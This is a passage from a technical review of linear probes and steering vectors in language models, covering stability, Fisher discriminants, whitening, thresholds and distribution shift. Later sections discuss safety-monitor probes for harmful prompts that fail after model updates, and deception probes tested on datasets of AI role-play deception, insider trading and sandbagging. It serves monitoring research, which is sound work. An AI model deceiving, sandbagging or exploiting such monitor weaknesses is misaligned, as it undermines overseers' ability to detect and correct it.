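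*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), the master's thesis on the same experiments, shows how averaging produces stability. For the datasets that were hardest to steer, the differences for individual questions were on average more than four times as long as the steering vector, because most of each difference cancelled in the average. For the easiest, they were about twice as long. At a ratio of four, each difference has a squared length of about 15 units from scatter for every unit in the common direction. Averaging over 250 questions reduces the 15 units to 0.06, so two vectors from separate sets of 250 questions would have a cosine of about 1/1.06, or 0.94. Even these hard datasets would therefore pass a test of stability.

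How quickly a direction settles is more informative than how stable it eventually becomes. Braun compared vectors from small subsets with the vector from all 500 questions. For most datasets, the cosine exceeded 0.95 by 150 questions, and the easily steered ones generally needed fewer questions to reach that level. The subsets came from the same 500 questions, so the cosines overstate how well vectors from separate samples would agree.

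Using pairs also makes the direction more stable than the overlap would suggest. Both answers in a pair follow the same question, so subtracting their activations cancels much of the question's effect. When a classifier receives a single activation, the variation between questions remains in its scores. The answer letters probably add to the overlap. The matching answer is "A" for some questions and "B" for others, so the letter's effect can cancel in the average while still spreading the activations within each class.

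Braun also trained two kinds of linear classifier on the activations and found that the classes overlapped little or not at all along the classifiers' directions, even for a dataset that was hard to steer. This is weak evidence that the classes are separable, because the plots show the same 1,000 activations that the classifiers were trained on, and a linear classifier with 4,096 weights can fit that many activations however they are labeled.

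Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) found a similar relationship between separation and steering in a larger study, *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, which tested six models on 38 datasets. They measured separation by dividing the squared length of the mean difference by the sum of the two classes' total variances. This ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with how strongly the model responded to steering, and the correlation was still 0.74 after they controlled for the dataset or the layer. In artificial data with a known true direction, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the estimated and true directions.

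The stability formula predicts the second result, since the cosine rises with this ratio when the number of examples is fixed. But the ratio does not measure overlap along the steering vector, because it uses the variance in all directions. It is 2,048 times as large in the unequal-variance example above as in the equal-variance one, yet the accuracy is 0.60 in both. Bhattarai and Alhanai also point out that their results are correlations, so a third factor could explain both the separation and the success of steering. Braun and colleagues' d′ is more direct evidence about overlap, but it comes from one model and only from multiple-choice questions.

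### When directions agree for another reason

A direction can also be stable because it reflects a property other than the one the classifier is meant to detect. If the complaints in a dataset are longer than the other messages, the difference between the two groups' mean activations will partly reflect length. New samples from the same dataset will reproduce that difference, whatever their size. Resampling can therefore test whether the difference is consistent within the dataset, but it can't identify which property produces it.

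Braun's thesis, which compares seven ways of writing the prompts for steering vectors, contains a likely example. Some of the prompts include an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour. For two kinds of prompt with instructions and no appended answer, ten pairs were enough to produce a vector with a cosine above 0.95 with the full vector on most datasets, but these vectors were no better at steering overall. One plausible reason for their stability is that every pair contained the same two instructions, so the difference between the instructions shifted every pair in the same way. A vector that is highly reproducible within one prompt format can also point in a different direction in another. Vectors for the same behaviour from different kinds of prompt had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, although the low values arise partly because some prompts end with an answer and others do not, so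 the activations come from different steps in the model's output.

A shared offset also makes the directions for different properties more similar. Suppose a researcher subtracts the mean activation of billing complaints from that of ordinary messages, then does the same for delivery complaints. Both vectors contain the difference between ordinary messages and complaints in general. If this common part has length 2 and each vector also has its own part of length 1, with all the parts at right angles, the cosine between the vectors is 4/5. The common part accounts for this high similarity, but it doesn't help distinguish billing complaints from delivery complaints because it is the same for both.

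The cosine itself can mislead as well, because it gives equal weight to directions in which activations vary a lot and directions in which they hardly vary at all. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* compares two probes, with weights w_A and w_B, by a cosine that takes the covariance Σ of the test data into account:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A · w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)

In one study, the correlation between two probes' scores explained 98% of the variance in how well a probe trained on one kind of truthfulness ranked examples of another kind, measured by AUROC. The ordinary cosine similarity between their directions explained 56%, and in one condition only 1%.

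Two probes can have similar directions but produce quite different scores. For example, if two-dimensional activations have variance 1 in the first direction and 100 in the second, probes with weights (1, 0) and (0.98, 0.20) have an ordinary cosine of 0.98, but their scores have a correlation of only 0.44, because the second probe's small second weight multiplies a large variation. Two probes can also have a low cosine and almost the same scores if they differ only in directions where the activations barely vary.

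### A study of medical reasoning errors

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, investigated whether activations reveal why a model answered a medical question wrongly, and whether the same information can be used to correct it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 10,178 questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, ten times each with step-by-step reasoning. Liu divided the wrong answers into three types:

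- Overthinking: the model answered the same question correctly in at least six of the ten attempts.
- Knowledge deficit: the reasoning contains false medical facts.
- Broken reasoning: the facts are mostly right but the logic that connects them fails.

Another language model, Claude Haiku, assigned the second and third labels, and Liu excluded unclear cases. The analysis used the last token's activation at every layer for 2,000 answers of each type and 6,000 correct answers. For each type, Liu subtracted the mean activation of the wrong answers from that of the correct ones and scaled the result to length 1.

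The average cosine between these three contrastive vectors was 0.82. But a linear classifier was only 51.5% accurate at telling the three types apart on held-out answers, even at the best layer. Chance is 33.3%, and a control with shuffled labels reached 34.6%.

The cosine of 0.82 compares vectors for different errors, so it doesn't measure stability. It mostly reflects a shared offset, because about 88% of each vector's squared length lies along one common direction from incorrect to correct answers. All three vectors use the same correct answers, but that can't fully explain the overlap. The difference between the overthinking and knowledge-deficit means doesn't involve the correct answers, and its cosine with the direction of correctness was still 0.86. In a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, the vectors were much less alike, with an average cosine of 0.34, but accuracy was only slightly lower,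 at 46.9%. Agreement between the vectors was therefore a poor guide to how well a classifier could separate the errors.

Liu measured the stability of the direction from incorrect to correct answers. A vector computed from 1,980 of the answers had a cosine above 0.99 with the vector from all of them, although the larger sample included the smaller one. Yet a linear probe for correctness had an AUROC of about 0.72, which corresponds to a D of only 0.8 in the Gaussian model. The direction also changed with the sampling temperature. Liu generated the original answers at temperature 0.8. With answers generated at 0.1, which makes the model's choice of words less random, the vector's cosine with the original fell to 0.41 at the layers that classified best. Neither the smaller sample nor the different mix of errors explained the drop.

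The probe was 71.6% accurate on the narrower task of telling overthinking from the other two errors, compared with 66.7% for always answering "not overthinking". The probe found only 34% of the overthinking cases. The p-value was about 10⁻¹⁶, but in a large sample, a small difference can produce a tiny p-value, just as it can produce a stable direction. The paper's abstract reports 71.6% as balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, but the main text reports a balanced accuracy of 62.3%.

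Liu then added the vectors to the model's activations while it answered 1,273 new questions. Vectors chosen for the type of error changed accuracy by −0.2 points (95% confidence interval −2.8 to 2.4). Adding the shared component lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. None of 29 settings from five families of linear methods reliably improved accuracy, although the ones Liu examined more closely changed 38% to 56% of the answers.

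Overlap between the two classes accounts for part of this failure. Even when Liu shifted the overthinking activations by the gap between the class means, only 58% moved closer to the correct class. If closeness means distance to the class mean, an activation moves closer exactly when it started nearer to the overthinking mean than to the correct-class mean. A nearest-mean classifier would then get 58% of the overthinking cases right.

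Liu's main explanation is instead that the error vectors share directions with the computation that produces correct answers. Erasing the overthinking direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while erasing random directions made little difference on average. But a small neural network that Liu trained to adjust each activation individually raised accuracy by 2.8 points. The failure of a fixed vector therefore does not rule out other interventions or show how much a classifier could extract.

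The results from nonlinear classifiers are better evidence of a ceiling. A small neural network was no more accurate than the linear probe, and a support vector machine with curved boundaries raised the AUROC for correctness only from 0.720 to 0.734. If a curved boundary had separated the classes well, at least one of these classifiers should have done much better than the linear probe. Liu concludes that linear probes come close to the ceiling, which seems right for classifiers of this size and training sets of a few thousand answers.

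The labels cause some of this ceiling. A stronger language model often disagreed with Haiku about whether an error was a knowledge deficit or broken reasoning, and Liu simulated the disagreement by flipping 37% of these labels. If 37% of them were wrong, a classifier that correctly identified the true type of every error would score only 75% on the three-way task, so 51.5% is closer to the maximum possible score than it looks.

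The activations may also contain information about the labels that these classifiers miss even at their highest accuracy. Haiku assigned its labels from the question, the correct answer and the model's reasoning. The activations in principle identify the question and the reasoning, so they contain almost all the information Haiku had. The linear probes received only the 50 directions in which the activations varied most. Using 20 or 100 directions changed accuracy by at most half a point, but even 100 directions leave out thousands with little variance, where a small difference between the classes could still be large compared with the noise.

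## Why can reweighting the same activations raise accuracy?

The mean difference weights each direction by how far apart the class averages are along it, regardless of how widely individual examples scatter along that direction. Weights that also account for this scatter can separate the same activations far better. Ronald Fisher derived the best such weights in 1936.

### The Fisher discriminant

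Let Δ again be the difference between the class means, and let Σ be the within-class covariance. If a probe has weights w, the mean scores of the two classes differ by wᵀΔ, and the scores within a class have variance wᵀΣw. The squared separation is therefore

D² = (wᵀΔ)² / (wᵀΣw)

To find the weights that make it largest, substitute u = Σ^(1/2)w. The ratio becomes (uᵀΣ^(−1/2)Δ)²/(uᵀu), which depends only on the angle between u and Σ^(−1/2)Δ and is largest when the two vectors point the same way. In terms of w, this gives the Fisher discriminant and its separation:

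w = Σ⁻¹Δ, with D² = ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ

The eigenvectors of Σ are directions at right angles to each other in which the scatter is uncorrelated. If Δ has component δᵢ along the i-th eigenvector, and the variance there is vᵢ, the discriminant gives that direction a weight of δᵢ/vᵢ, and

D² = δ₁²/v₁ + δ₂²/v₂ + … + δ_d²/v_d

A small difference in a quiet direction, one with little variance, can therefore contribute more than a large difference in a noisy one.

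Suppose the means of complaints and other messages differ by 1 in one direction and by 0.2 in another, so Δ = (1, 0.2), and the variances in those directions are 25 and 0.01. The first direction contributes 1/25 = 0.04 to D², and the second contributes 0.04/0.01 = 4. But the mean-difference classifier gives the first direction five times as much weight as the second, so noise from the first direction accounts for almost all the variation in its scores. Its D is 0.21 and its accuracy is 0.54. The discriminant gives the directions weights of 0.04 and 20, which raises D to 2.01 and accuracy to 0.84. If both classes are Gaussian with this covariance, no other classifier can do better.

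A direction with little noise can combine several numbers in the activation. Suppose two of the numbers share the same noise, with a standard deviation of 5, and each also has its own noise, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Complaints raise the first number by 1 on average and leave the second unchanged. The mean difference uses only the first number and has a D of 0.20. Subtracting the second number from the first removes the shared noise and raises D to 2.4, even though the second number alone carries no information about complaints.

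### What whitening can and cannot improve

Whitening applies the same correction to the activations instead of the weights. It replaces each activation x with Σ^(−1/2)x, which divides the component along each eigenvector by its standard deviation. The variance within a class is then 1 in every direction, and the mean difference of the whitened activations gives the same scores as the Fisher discriminant on the original ones. Many researchers only divide each number in the activation by its own standard deviation. In the example with shared noise, the two numbers have almost the same variance, so this would leave D near 0.20.

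Whitening can't improve the best unrestricted linear probe. It is an invertible linear map, and for any weights w,

wᵀx = (Σ^(1/2)w)ᵀ(Σ^(−1/2)x)

Every linear probe on the original activations therefore has a counterpart on the whitened ones that gives the same scores, and vice versa. Whitening also leaves the mutual information between activation and label unchanged. If an unpenalized linear probe fails on the original activations despite ample data and complete training, it will fail on the whitened ones too.

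Whitening helps classifiers that do not already correct for the activations' covariance, such as mean-difference probes and nearest-centroid classifiers. A nearest-centroid classifier assigns an activation to the class with the closer mean, which is equivalent to using a mean-difference probe with its threshold halfway between the means. Cosine similarity to a class average depends mostly on the directions with the most variance, so whitening can greatly change its results.

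Whitening can also help regularised probes. In the two-direction example, the log-odds that a message is a complaint are a linear function of the activation, with the same weights as the discriminant, 0.04 and 20. A common penalty on a logistic probe is proportional to the sum of its squared weights, which is about 400 here. After whitening, the same probe has weights of 0.2 and 2, and the sum is about 4. On the original activations, the penalty can therefore suppress the quiet direction, which provides nearly all of the separation. A weaker penalty would also solve this problem but could increase overfitting.

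A researcher with few labelled messages could use the labels only to estimate the mean difference Δ, and estimate the covariance from many unlabelled messages from the same source. Σ measures variation within each class, whereas unlabelled messages give the total covariance, Σ + π(1 − π)ΔΔᵀ, where π is the share of complaints. The extra term adds variation only along Δ, so multiplying Δ by the inverse of the total covariance gives a vector in the same direction as Σ⁻¹Δ.

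### Too few examples for the covariance

With 4,096 numbers per activation, the covariance matrix has over eight million distinct entries. Estimating it from the training examples costs accuracy, even when there are more examples than dimensions. For two equally common Gaussian classes in d dimensions and n labelled examples, a standard approximation for the accuracy of the estimated discriminant on new data is

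accuracy ≈ Φ( (D/2) · D/√(D² + 4d/n) · √(1 − d/n) )

The second factor is the loss from estimating the mean difference, familiar from the two-Gaussian model, and the third is the loss from estimating the covariance. For d = 4,096 and a true D of 2:

| Labelled examples (n) | Accuracy if the covariance is known | Accuracy if it is estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
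| 50,000 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| No limit | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The discriminant divides by the estimated variances, so it gives the most weight to the directions that happened to vary least in the sample. This can make its apparent D on its own training data high even when the labels are random. With 5,000 examples, it would be about 4.3. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) reports a D above 20 for every task, computed on the probes' training data. In the Gaussian model, a true D of 20 would mean almost no errors, so overfitting probably accounts for much of the reported value.

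With fewer examples than dimensions, the estimated covariance is singular. It assigns zero variance to thousands of directions in which the sample does not vary within a class, and it has no inverse. The usual remedy is a ridge term, a constant λ added to the variance in every direction:

w_λ = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ

This direction approaches the mean difference as λ grows. As λ shrinks to zero, it approaches the Fisher discriminant if Σ has an inverse. If Σ is singular, it approaches the part of the mean difference that lies in the zero-variance directions. Along that part, all training examples of a class get the same score, but new examples of that class may get different scores.

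In the two-direction example, λ = 0.01 halves the weight on the quiet direction and leaves D at 2.00. With λ = 12.5, the two variances become 37.5 and 12.51, so most of the relative difference between them is gone, and D drops to 0.22. A ridge that is large compared with the quiet variances therefore brings back the problem that the discriminant was meant to solve. Increasing λ reduces the effect of noise in the estimated covariance, but it also obscures real differences in variance.

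### Mean difference and discriminant in three models

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) gives the clearest evidence of how much the correction helps in practice. Sadeghi and Becker computed w_λ for 13 values of λ, plus the mean difference itself, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They expressed λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension, because the scale of activations differs so much between models. The value of τ is about 0.01 in Llama and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma. Their values of λ ranged from 0.001τ to 1,000τ.

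Sadeghi and Becker used the last token's activation at a layer slightly before the middle of each network. For truthfulness, each text was a question from TruthfulQA, a collection designed around common misconceptions, followed by a true or false answer. They estimated the directions from 2,944 answers and tested them on 2,938 answers to other questions. For sentiment, they used 1,000 Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses for estimation and another 1,000 for testing.

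In all six combinations of model and concept, probing worked best near λ = τ, with a held-out AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. The mean difference reached only 0.60 to 0.89. For truthfulness in Gemma, the mean difference had an AUROC of 0.596 and the best direction had 0.968. Under the Gaussian model, these correspond to D values of 0.3 and 2.6, a gap similar to the one in the worked example. The means, covariance and test texts were the same for both directions, so the improvement comes from the weights alone.

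The ridge of λ = 12.5 that worked badly in the two-direction example was also equal to τ, since the average of 25 and 0.01 is about 12.5. τ was that large because the example had only one quiet direction. If it had 4,096 dimensions, one with variance 25 and the rest with 0.01, τ would be 0.016, and a ridge of that size would leave D at 1.99. Real activations have most of their variance in relatively few directions, so τ is far below the variance of the noisiest ones. At λ = τ, the discriminant still gives the noisiest directions much less weight, while the ridge limits the weight it gives to directions with very small estimated variances.

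The result also holds at other layers. In a sweep over ten depths, the best AUROC for truthfulness or sentiment varied by at most 0.04 from three eighths of the way through the network onwards. But Sadeghi and Becker estimated and tested the truthfulness directions on the same collection of questions and did not test them on other data about truth.

The mean difference sometimes works well as a probe. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) used activations from Llama-3.1-8B at the end of the prompt to predict whether the model would follow the user's or the system's instruction. The mean difference, a covariance-corrected version and logistic regression all separated the two outcomes cleanly, each at a different layer. The main remaining variation was still partly aligned with the score for the mean difference, but not for the other two methods. The corrected version peaked at 0.97, which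 was 17 points higher than a classifier using surface features of the prompt.

### Why the best probe steers poorly

Sadeghi and Becker also used each direction as a steering vector, starting at the last token of the prompt. For truthfulness, they measured how much the vector raised the likelihood of the true answer relative to the best false one. For sentiment, they measured the shift from negative to positive words after "Overall, the experience was". Stronger steering generally has larger effects, so they compared directions at strengths that changed the model's next-word predictions on 200 unrelated sentences by the same amount.

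Steering worked best with λ between 10τ and 316τ, where the direction is closer to the mean difference than the best probe is, in all six combinations of model and concept. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's effect. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% better. When probing and steering used the same kind of text, the intermediate direction's advantage for sentiment disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen, but steering still worked best with directions nearer the mean difference in all six combinations. The same was true in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept in the sweep. The exception was an early layer of Llama where the mean difference did not steer truthfulness at all.

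Such a split can arise in the example of two numbers with shared noise. The probe needs a negative weight on the second number to cancel noise, but complaints do not change that number. Adding the probe's weights to an activation would lower it anyway, so part of the push would go into a change unrelated to complaints. Sadeghi and Becker tested a simple version of this idea by assuming that only the component of the push along the mean difference affects the model's behaviour. The direction at λ = τ has a cosine of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, so this component is small. The side-effect limit allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as along the mean difference, which is not enough to compensate. Predictions from this assumption had correlations of 0.91 to 1.00 with the measured steering curves, although they underestimated the effect in Gemma and some of the gains for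 sentiment.

A direction's success at steering is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy as a probe. Gemma's mean difference changed the model's answers even though it ranked true and false answers only slightly better than chance. The split was less clear for a third concept, whether the model could answer a factual question correctly. In two of the three models, the best probe raised the rate of "I don't know" answers about as much as the mean difference did.

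Probes also transferred better between models than steering vectors did. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the models' activations on neutral text and used them to transfer the directions from one model to another. A transferred probe kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe, while a transferred mean difference kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect. Part of the probes' advantage comes from using AUROC, which changes only slightly near 1 even when much of the separation is lost. Measured by D, the probes kept only 65% to 79%, and they did better than steering in nine of the twelve comparisons, compared with eleven when measured by AUROC.

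### Why useful features can have little variance

A network can put useful information in directions along which its activations vary little. The accuracy of its output depends on how well a feature stands out from the noise around it, and a feature can stand out without accounting for a large share of the total variance. A later layer can compensate for a small difference with a large weight.

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, studied how such imbalances arise. They trained small four-layer networks on vectors of 32 bits to output two independent features. The easy feature was the value of one bit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The trained networks output both features perfectly on new inputs. The researchers then took the activations just before the output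 and measured how much of their variance each feature's value could explain.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later discussion of these experiments, reports that the easy feature explains over 50% of the variance and the hard feature only about 5%. Yet the linear output layer computes both features without error from the same activations, so the hard feature is also linearly extractable. In a plot of the two directions with the most variance, the activations form two clusters based on the easy feature, and the hard feature has no visible effect.

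Learning order explains part of the difference. The networks learn the easy feature first, and its variance keeps growing long after accuracy on it reaches 100%, especially while they learn the hard feature. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first, the difference shrank but did not disappear. They also found that a network can compute a hard feature through different intermediate steps, which spread the variance over more directions. The difference disappeared when they trained the hard feature first and also counted the variance from every pattern of the four relevant bits.

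A feature's frequency in the training data can have similar effects, as can how early it appears in a transformer's output. The interaction of architecture, optimiser and task can weaken or even reverse these biases, and these experiments used networks much simpler than a language model. Still, the experiments show that variance is a poor measure of a feature's usefulness. Liu's probes for medical errors used only the directions with the most variance, so they may have missed useful features with low variance.

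### When the mean difference generalises better

The discriminant's advantage depends on the low-variance directions keeping the same variance and class difference on new data. In the two-direction example, suppose that the variance in the second direction is 4 on new data instead of 0.01. The discriminant's D falls from 2.01 to 0.10, while the mean difference's D stays at 0.21. If instead the variances stay the same but the class difference in the second direction changes from 0.2 to −0.2, the discriminant ranks a random complaint above a random other message only 8% of the time. The mean difference still does so 55% of the time. Its performance drops little because it barely uses the second direction.

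Such changes matter because a small, consistent difference may reflect a quirk of the training data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) prioritizes a probe's performance on new kinds of data over its score on the original kind because earlier truthfulness probes had failed on simple negations. Those probes may have learned features that merely correlated with truth in their training data.

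The mean difference had a modest advantage in early tests of this kind. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. They trained probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard questions with Bob. They scored the probes on a scale where 0 matched a probe trained to predict Bob's wrong answers and 1 matched a probe trained on the correct answers with Alice. The mean difference averaged 0.69, logistic regression 0.68 and the Fisher discriminant 0.60.

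Within these averages, the mean difference generalised better from easy to hard questions, but not from Alice to Bob. Logistic regression also scored higher, 0.75 to 0.72, when both methods could use the activations for a true and a false answer to the same question. The mean difference's advantage over logistic regression was therefore small and depended on the set-up, but its advantage over the discriminant was larger.

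Mallen and colleagues suggested an explanation based on a proof by Nora Belrose, one of the study's researchers. Any linear probe that predicts better than a constant must give the positive class a higher average score, so its weights have a positive inner product with the mean difference. Moving an activation along the mean difference therefore raises the score of every such probe. The mean difference also influenced the models' output far more than the other directions did, and the researchers cited earlier arguments that variables with a causal role are more robust when the data change. The explanation fits the steering results of Sadeghi and Becker but remains a hypothesis about why the probes generalised.

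*How well do truth probes generalise?* compared eight methods on 18 datasets with Llama-2-13B-chat, training about 1,500 probes. A mean-difference probe transferred best, keeping 92.8% of the accuracy of the best probes trained directly on each dataset. Most methods performed similarly, but the Fisher discriminant was clearly worse on new datasets, despite being better on the data it was trained on. Each probe had only 400 training questions, and the model's activations have 5,120 numbers, so the poor transfer may be partly due to an unreliable estimate of the covariance. A comparison with well-chosen ridge terms would be needed to distinguish estimation error from a real change in the low-variance directions.

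More recent results point the same way only for some kinds of data. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes on medical facts in textbook language and tested them on other facts in several styles. For most styles, logistic regression and the mean difference had similar AUROCs. On clinical notes, written in telegraphic shorthand, the mean difference had a higher AUROC in all four models, by 0.070 on average. The study suggests that the regularised logistic probe relied too much on patterns specific to textbook prose, but it did not vary the penalty to test this explanation.

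Ying and colleagues predict how well a probe transfers to new data using the covariance-weighted cosine, which *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* had used for truthfulness in a single model. They applied it to three models and 24 datasets on truthfulness, gender and general language tasks, comparing each probe with a reference probe trained on the new data. In every condition, the covariance-weighted cosine between the two probes explained at least 93% of the variance in the first probe's AUROC on the new data, while the ordinary cosine explained between 6% and 72%.

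The proof assumes two equally common classes with Gaussian scores and a well-separated task. If the first probe has separation D on the new data, its AUROC is Φ(D/√2) and its weighted cosine with the Fisher discriminant is close to D/√(4 + D²). Both curves rise steeply, then level off at similar rates, so the AUROC is almost linear in the cosine. The relationship weakens if the reference is a mean difference, which explained only 79% of the variance, because the proof requires the reference to be close to the best direction for the new data.

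This prediction requires labelled examples from the new setting. A researcher can also use those examples to choose λ, by testing classifiers ranging from the discriminant to the mean difference. A few hundred examples may be enough to choose this one number, even when they are far too few to estimate a new covariance matrix.

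## Can poor accuracy come from the threshold or from a change of data?

A linear probe consists of a direction and a threshold. If the threshold is in the wrong place, the probe may do little better than guessing, even with the best possible direction.

### A shift that leaves the ranking intact

Suppose the scores for complaints have a mean of +1.5, the scores for other messages have a mean of −1.5, and each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so the separation D is 3. If half the messages are complaints and the threshold is 0, accuracy is Φ(1.5) = 0.93 and AUROC is Φ(3/√2) = 0.98.

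Now suppose every score in a new batch is 3 points higher. The mean is then 4.5 for complaints and 1.5 for other messages, so the probe flags nearly every complaint but also 93% of the other messages. Accuracy falls to 0.53. AUROC is still 0.98, because adding 3 to both scores in a pair doesn't change which one is higher.

Such a shift can happen without any change in how the model represents complaints. If the average activation moves by a vector m, the average score moves by wᵀm. For example, if a probe trained on chat messages is used on emails, anything that all the emails have in common could raise or lower every score by about the same amount.

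*proxymate* (2026) proves that a strictly monotone transformation of the scores leaves AUROC unchanged. This holds only for increasing functions, because a decreasing one reverses the ranking and turns an AUROC of A into 1 − A. AUROC therefore can't be used to detect a misplaced threshold, and changing the threshold can't raise a low AUROC.

*Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) compared the two kinds of failure on artificial data. A large shift lowered accuracy from 0.735 to 0.550, but AUROC stayed at 0.80. A new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy that retraining the probe would have recovered. Weakening the signal relative to the noise lowered AUROC to 0.76 in a mild case and 0.67 in a severe one. A new threshold then recovered only 17% of what retraining would have in the mild case and 37% in the severe one.

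Real models show the same pattern. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained linear probes to flag harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then replaced the underlying model with an updated version without changing the probes. In 11 of 18 comparisons, the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled or at least halved, yet AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. Replacing the base version of Mistral-7B with the chat version raised the share from 1.01% to 15.12%. Replacing an earlier chat version with a later one cut the share to about a twentieth of its previous value, and the proportion of harmful prompts the probe found fell from 74% to 37%.

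A uniform shift does not fully explain these changes, because the spread of the scores also changed. Shire and Kim used the new mean and standard deviation of the harmless prompts' scores to reproduce the change in the flagging rate, and came within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 comparisons. Among the 22 of these in which the rate had at least doubled or halved, they came that close in 77.3%. Some updates also changed the prompt format or the model's configuration, so the new weights may not be the only cause.

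### What data the repair needs

A researcher who has labelled examples from the new source can set the threshold midway between the two class averages. In the worked example, ten examples of each class put it within about 0.22 of the right value, and an error of that size lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point. Training a new 4,096-weight probe would take far more examples.

Without labels, the researcher can re-centre the scores by subtracting the change in their average. The average in the example rose from 0 to 3, so subtracting 3 restores the original accuracy. But this assumes that complaints are as common as before. If only 10% of the new messages are complaints, the new average is 1.8. Subtracting 1.8 leaves the other messages with a mean score of −0.3, and the probe flags 38% of them. Accuracy is then 0.66, while always answering "no" would give 0.90. The researcher can't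 tell from the average alone whether it rose because the scores shifted or because complaints became more common. Shire and Kim cite a recent result that no correction computed from unlabelled scores alone can be right for every model update.

They avoided the problem by using only harmless prompts. After each update, they ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the new model and set the threshold so that 1% of them exceeded it. This needs no new labels, since a harmless prompt remains harmless when the model changes. In all nine comparisons in the first part of the study, the flagging rate returned to its target. The method does not restore the share of harmful prompts that the probe finds. It is also less precise than placing a threshold midway between two averages, because only about ten of the 1,000 prompts determine where the top 1% begins.

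Stored examples can correct for a new model, but new inputs require examples from the new source, because old chat messages don't show how emails shift the scores. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), which tests classifiers of malicious prompts on datasets left out of training, reports that the best overall threshold on the predicted probability was 0.01 rather than the usual 0.5. This threshold raised F1, which combines the share of malicious prompts found with the share of flags that are correct, from 0.793 to 0.848. The best threshold also depended on the dataset.

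### Rare classes

The best threshold depends on how common each class is. In the worked example, with D = 3 and a share π of complaints, it lies at ln((1 − π)/π)/D:

| Share of complaints | Accuracy of always "no" | Accuracy at threshold 0 | Best threshold | Accuracy at best threshold | Complaints found at best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.933 | 0 | 0.933 | 93% |
| 10% | 0.900 | 0.933 | 0.73 | 0.966 | 78% |
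| 1% | 0.990 | 0.933 | 1.53 | 0.994 | 49% |

AUROC is 0.98 in every row. When 1% of messages are complaints, the original threshold is less accurate than always answering "no", and only one in eight flagged messages is a complaint. Even the best threshold is 0.4 points more accurate than always answering "no", and it misses half the complaints.

The gain disappears when the signal is weaker. If D is 0.5 and 10% of messages are complaints, the most accurate threshold is so high that the probe practically never outputs "yes". Its accuracy is 0.90, the same as if it always answered "no", although its AUROC is 0.64. So an accuracy equal to the share of the larger class is not evidence that the information is missing.

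### When the probe has learned a correlate

A new threshold can't help if the training direction tracked something that was only correlated with the property. Suppose that in the training data, complaints score 1 higher than other messages along a direction that reflects complaining and 2 higher along a direction that reflects length, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. The mean difference gives length twice as much weight as complaining and has an AUROC of 0.94. On new data where complaints are no longer than other messages, its AUROC drops to 0.62. If complaints are instead shorter by the same amount, it drops to 0.17. The complaining direction alone has an AUROC of 0.76 on all three datasets.

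The way researchers choose examples can make another variable correlate strongly with the label. Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026), in *Have I Seen Enough?*, trained probes to predict whether a video model had already seen the part of a video that answers a question. Elapsed time alone predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.950 when all the negative examples came from before that part, but only 0.527 when they came from both before and after it. The probes still worked in all seven models with the second set of negative examples, so they had not relied on time alone.

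A correlate can also go unnoticed when a probe transfers well between models. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models to recognise unsafe prompts and applied them to later models built from the same bases. The mean difference between unsafe and safe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, but AUROC on the original prompt collection changed by at most 0.027. In the equal-variance model with D = 3, even turning the probe by 35° lowers AUROC only from 0.98 to 0.96.

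Yet the same probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts from another collection, whose creators chose them because they sound harmful. A misplaced threshold could cause some of these flags. But the probes' AUROC advantage over a text-only classifier also shrank, from 0.15–0.20 on the original collection to 0.03–0.20 on the new one, and AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. This supports Tsatsos's conclusion that the probes respond partly to how harmful a prompt sounds.

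### Deception probes and reversed scores

Deception probes have produced some of the worst failures of this kind. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for linear probes that distinguish honest from deceptive responses by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. In 2026, a researcher tested similar probes on five open models with one to nine billion parameters, using three of Apollo's datasets, which cover role-playing, insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Each small model processed responses written by the 70B model, and a logistic probe received the average activation over each response.

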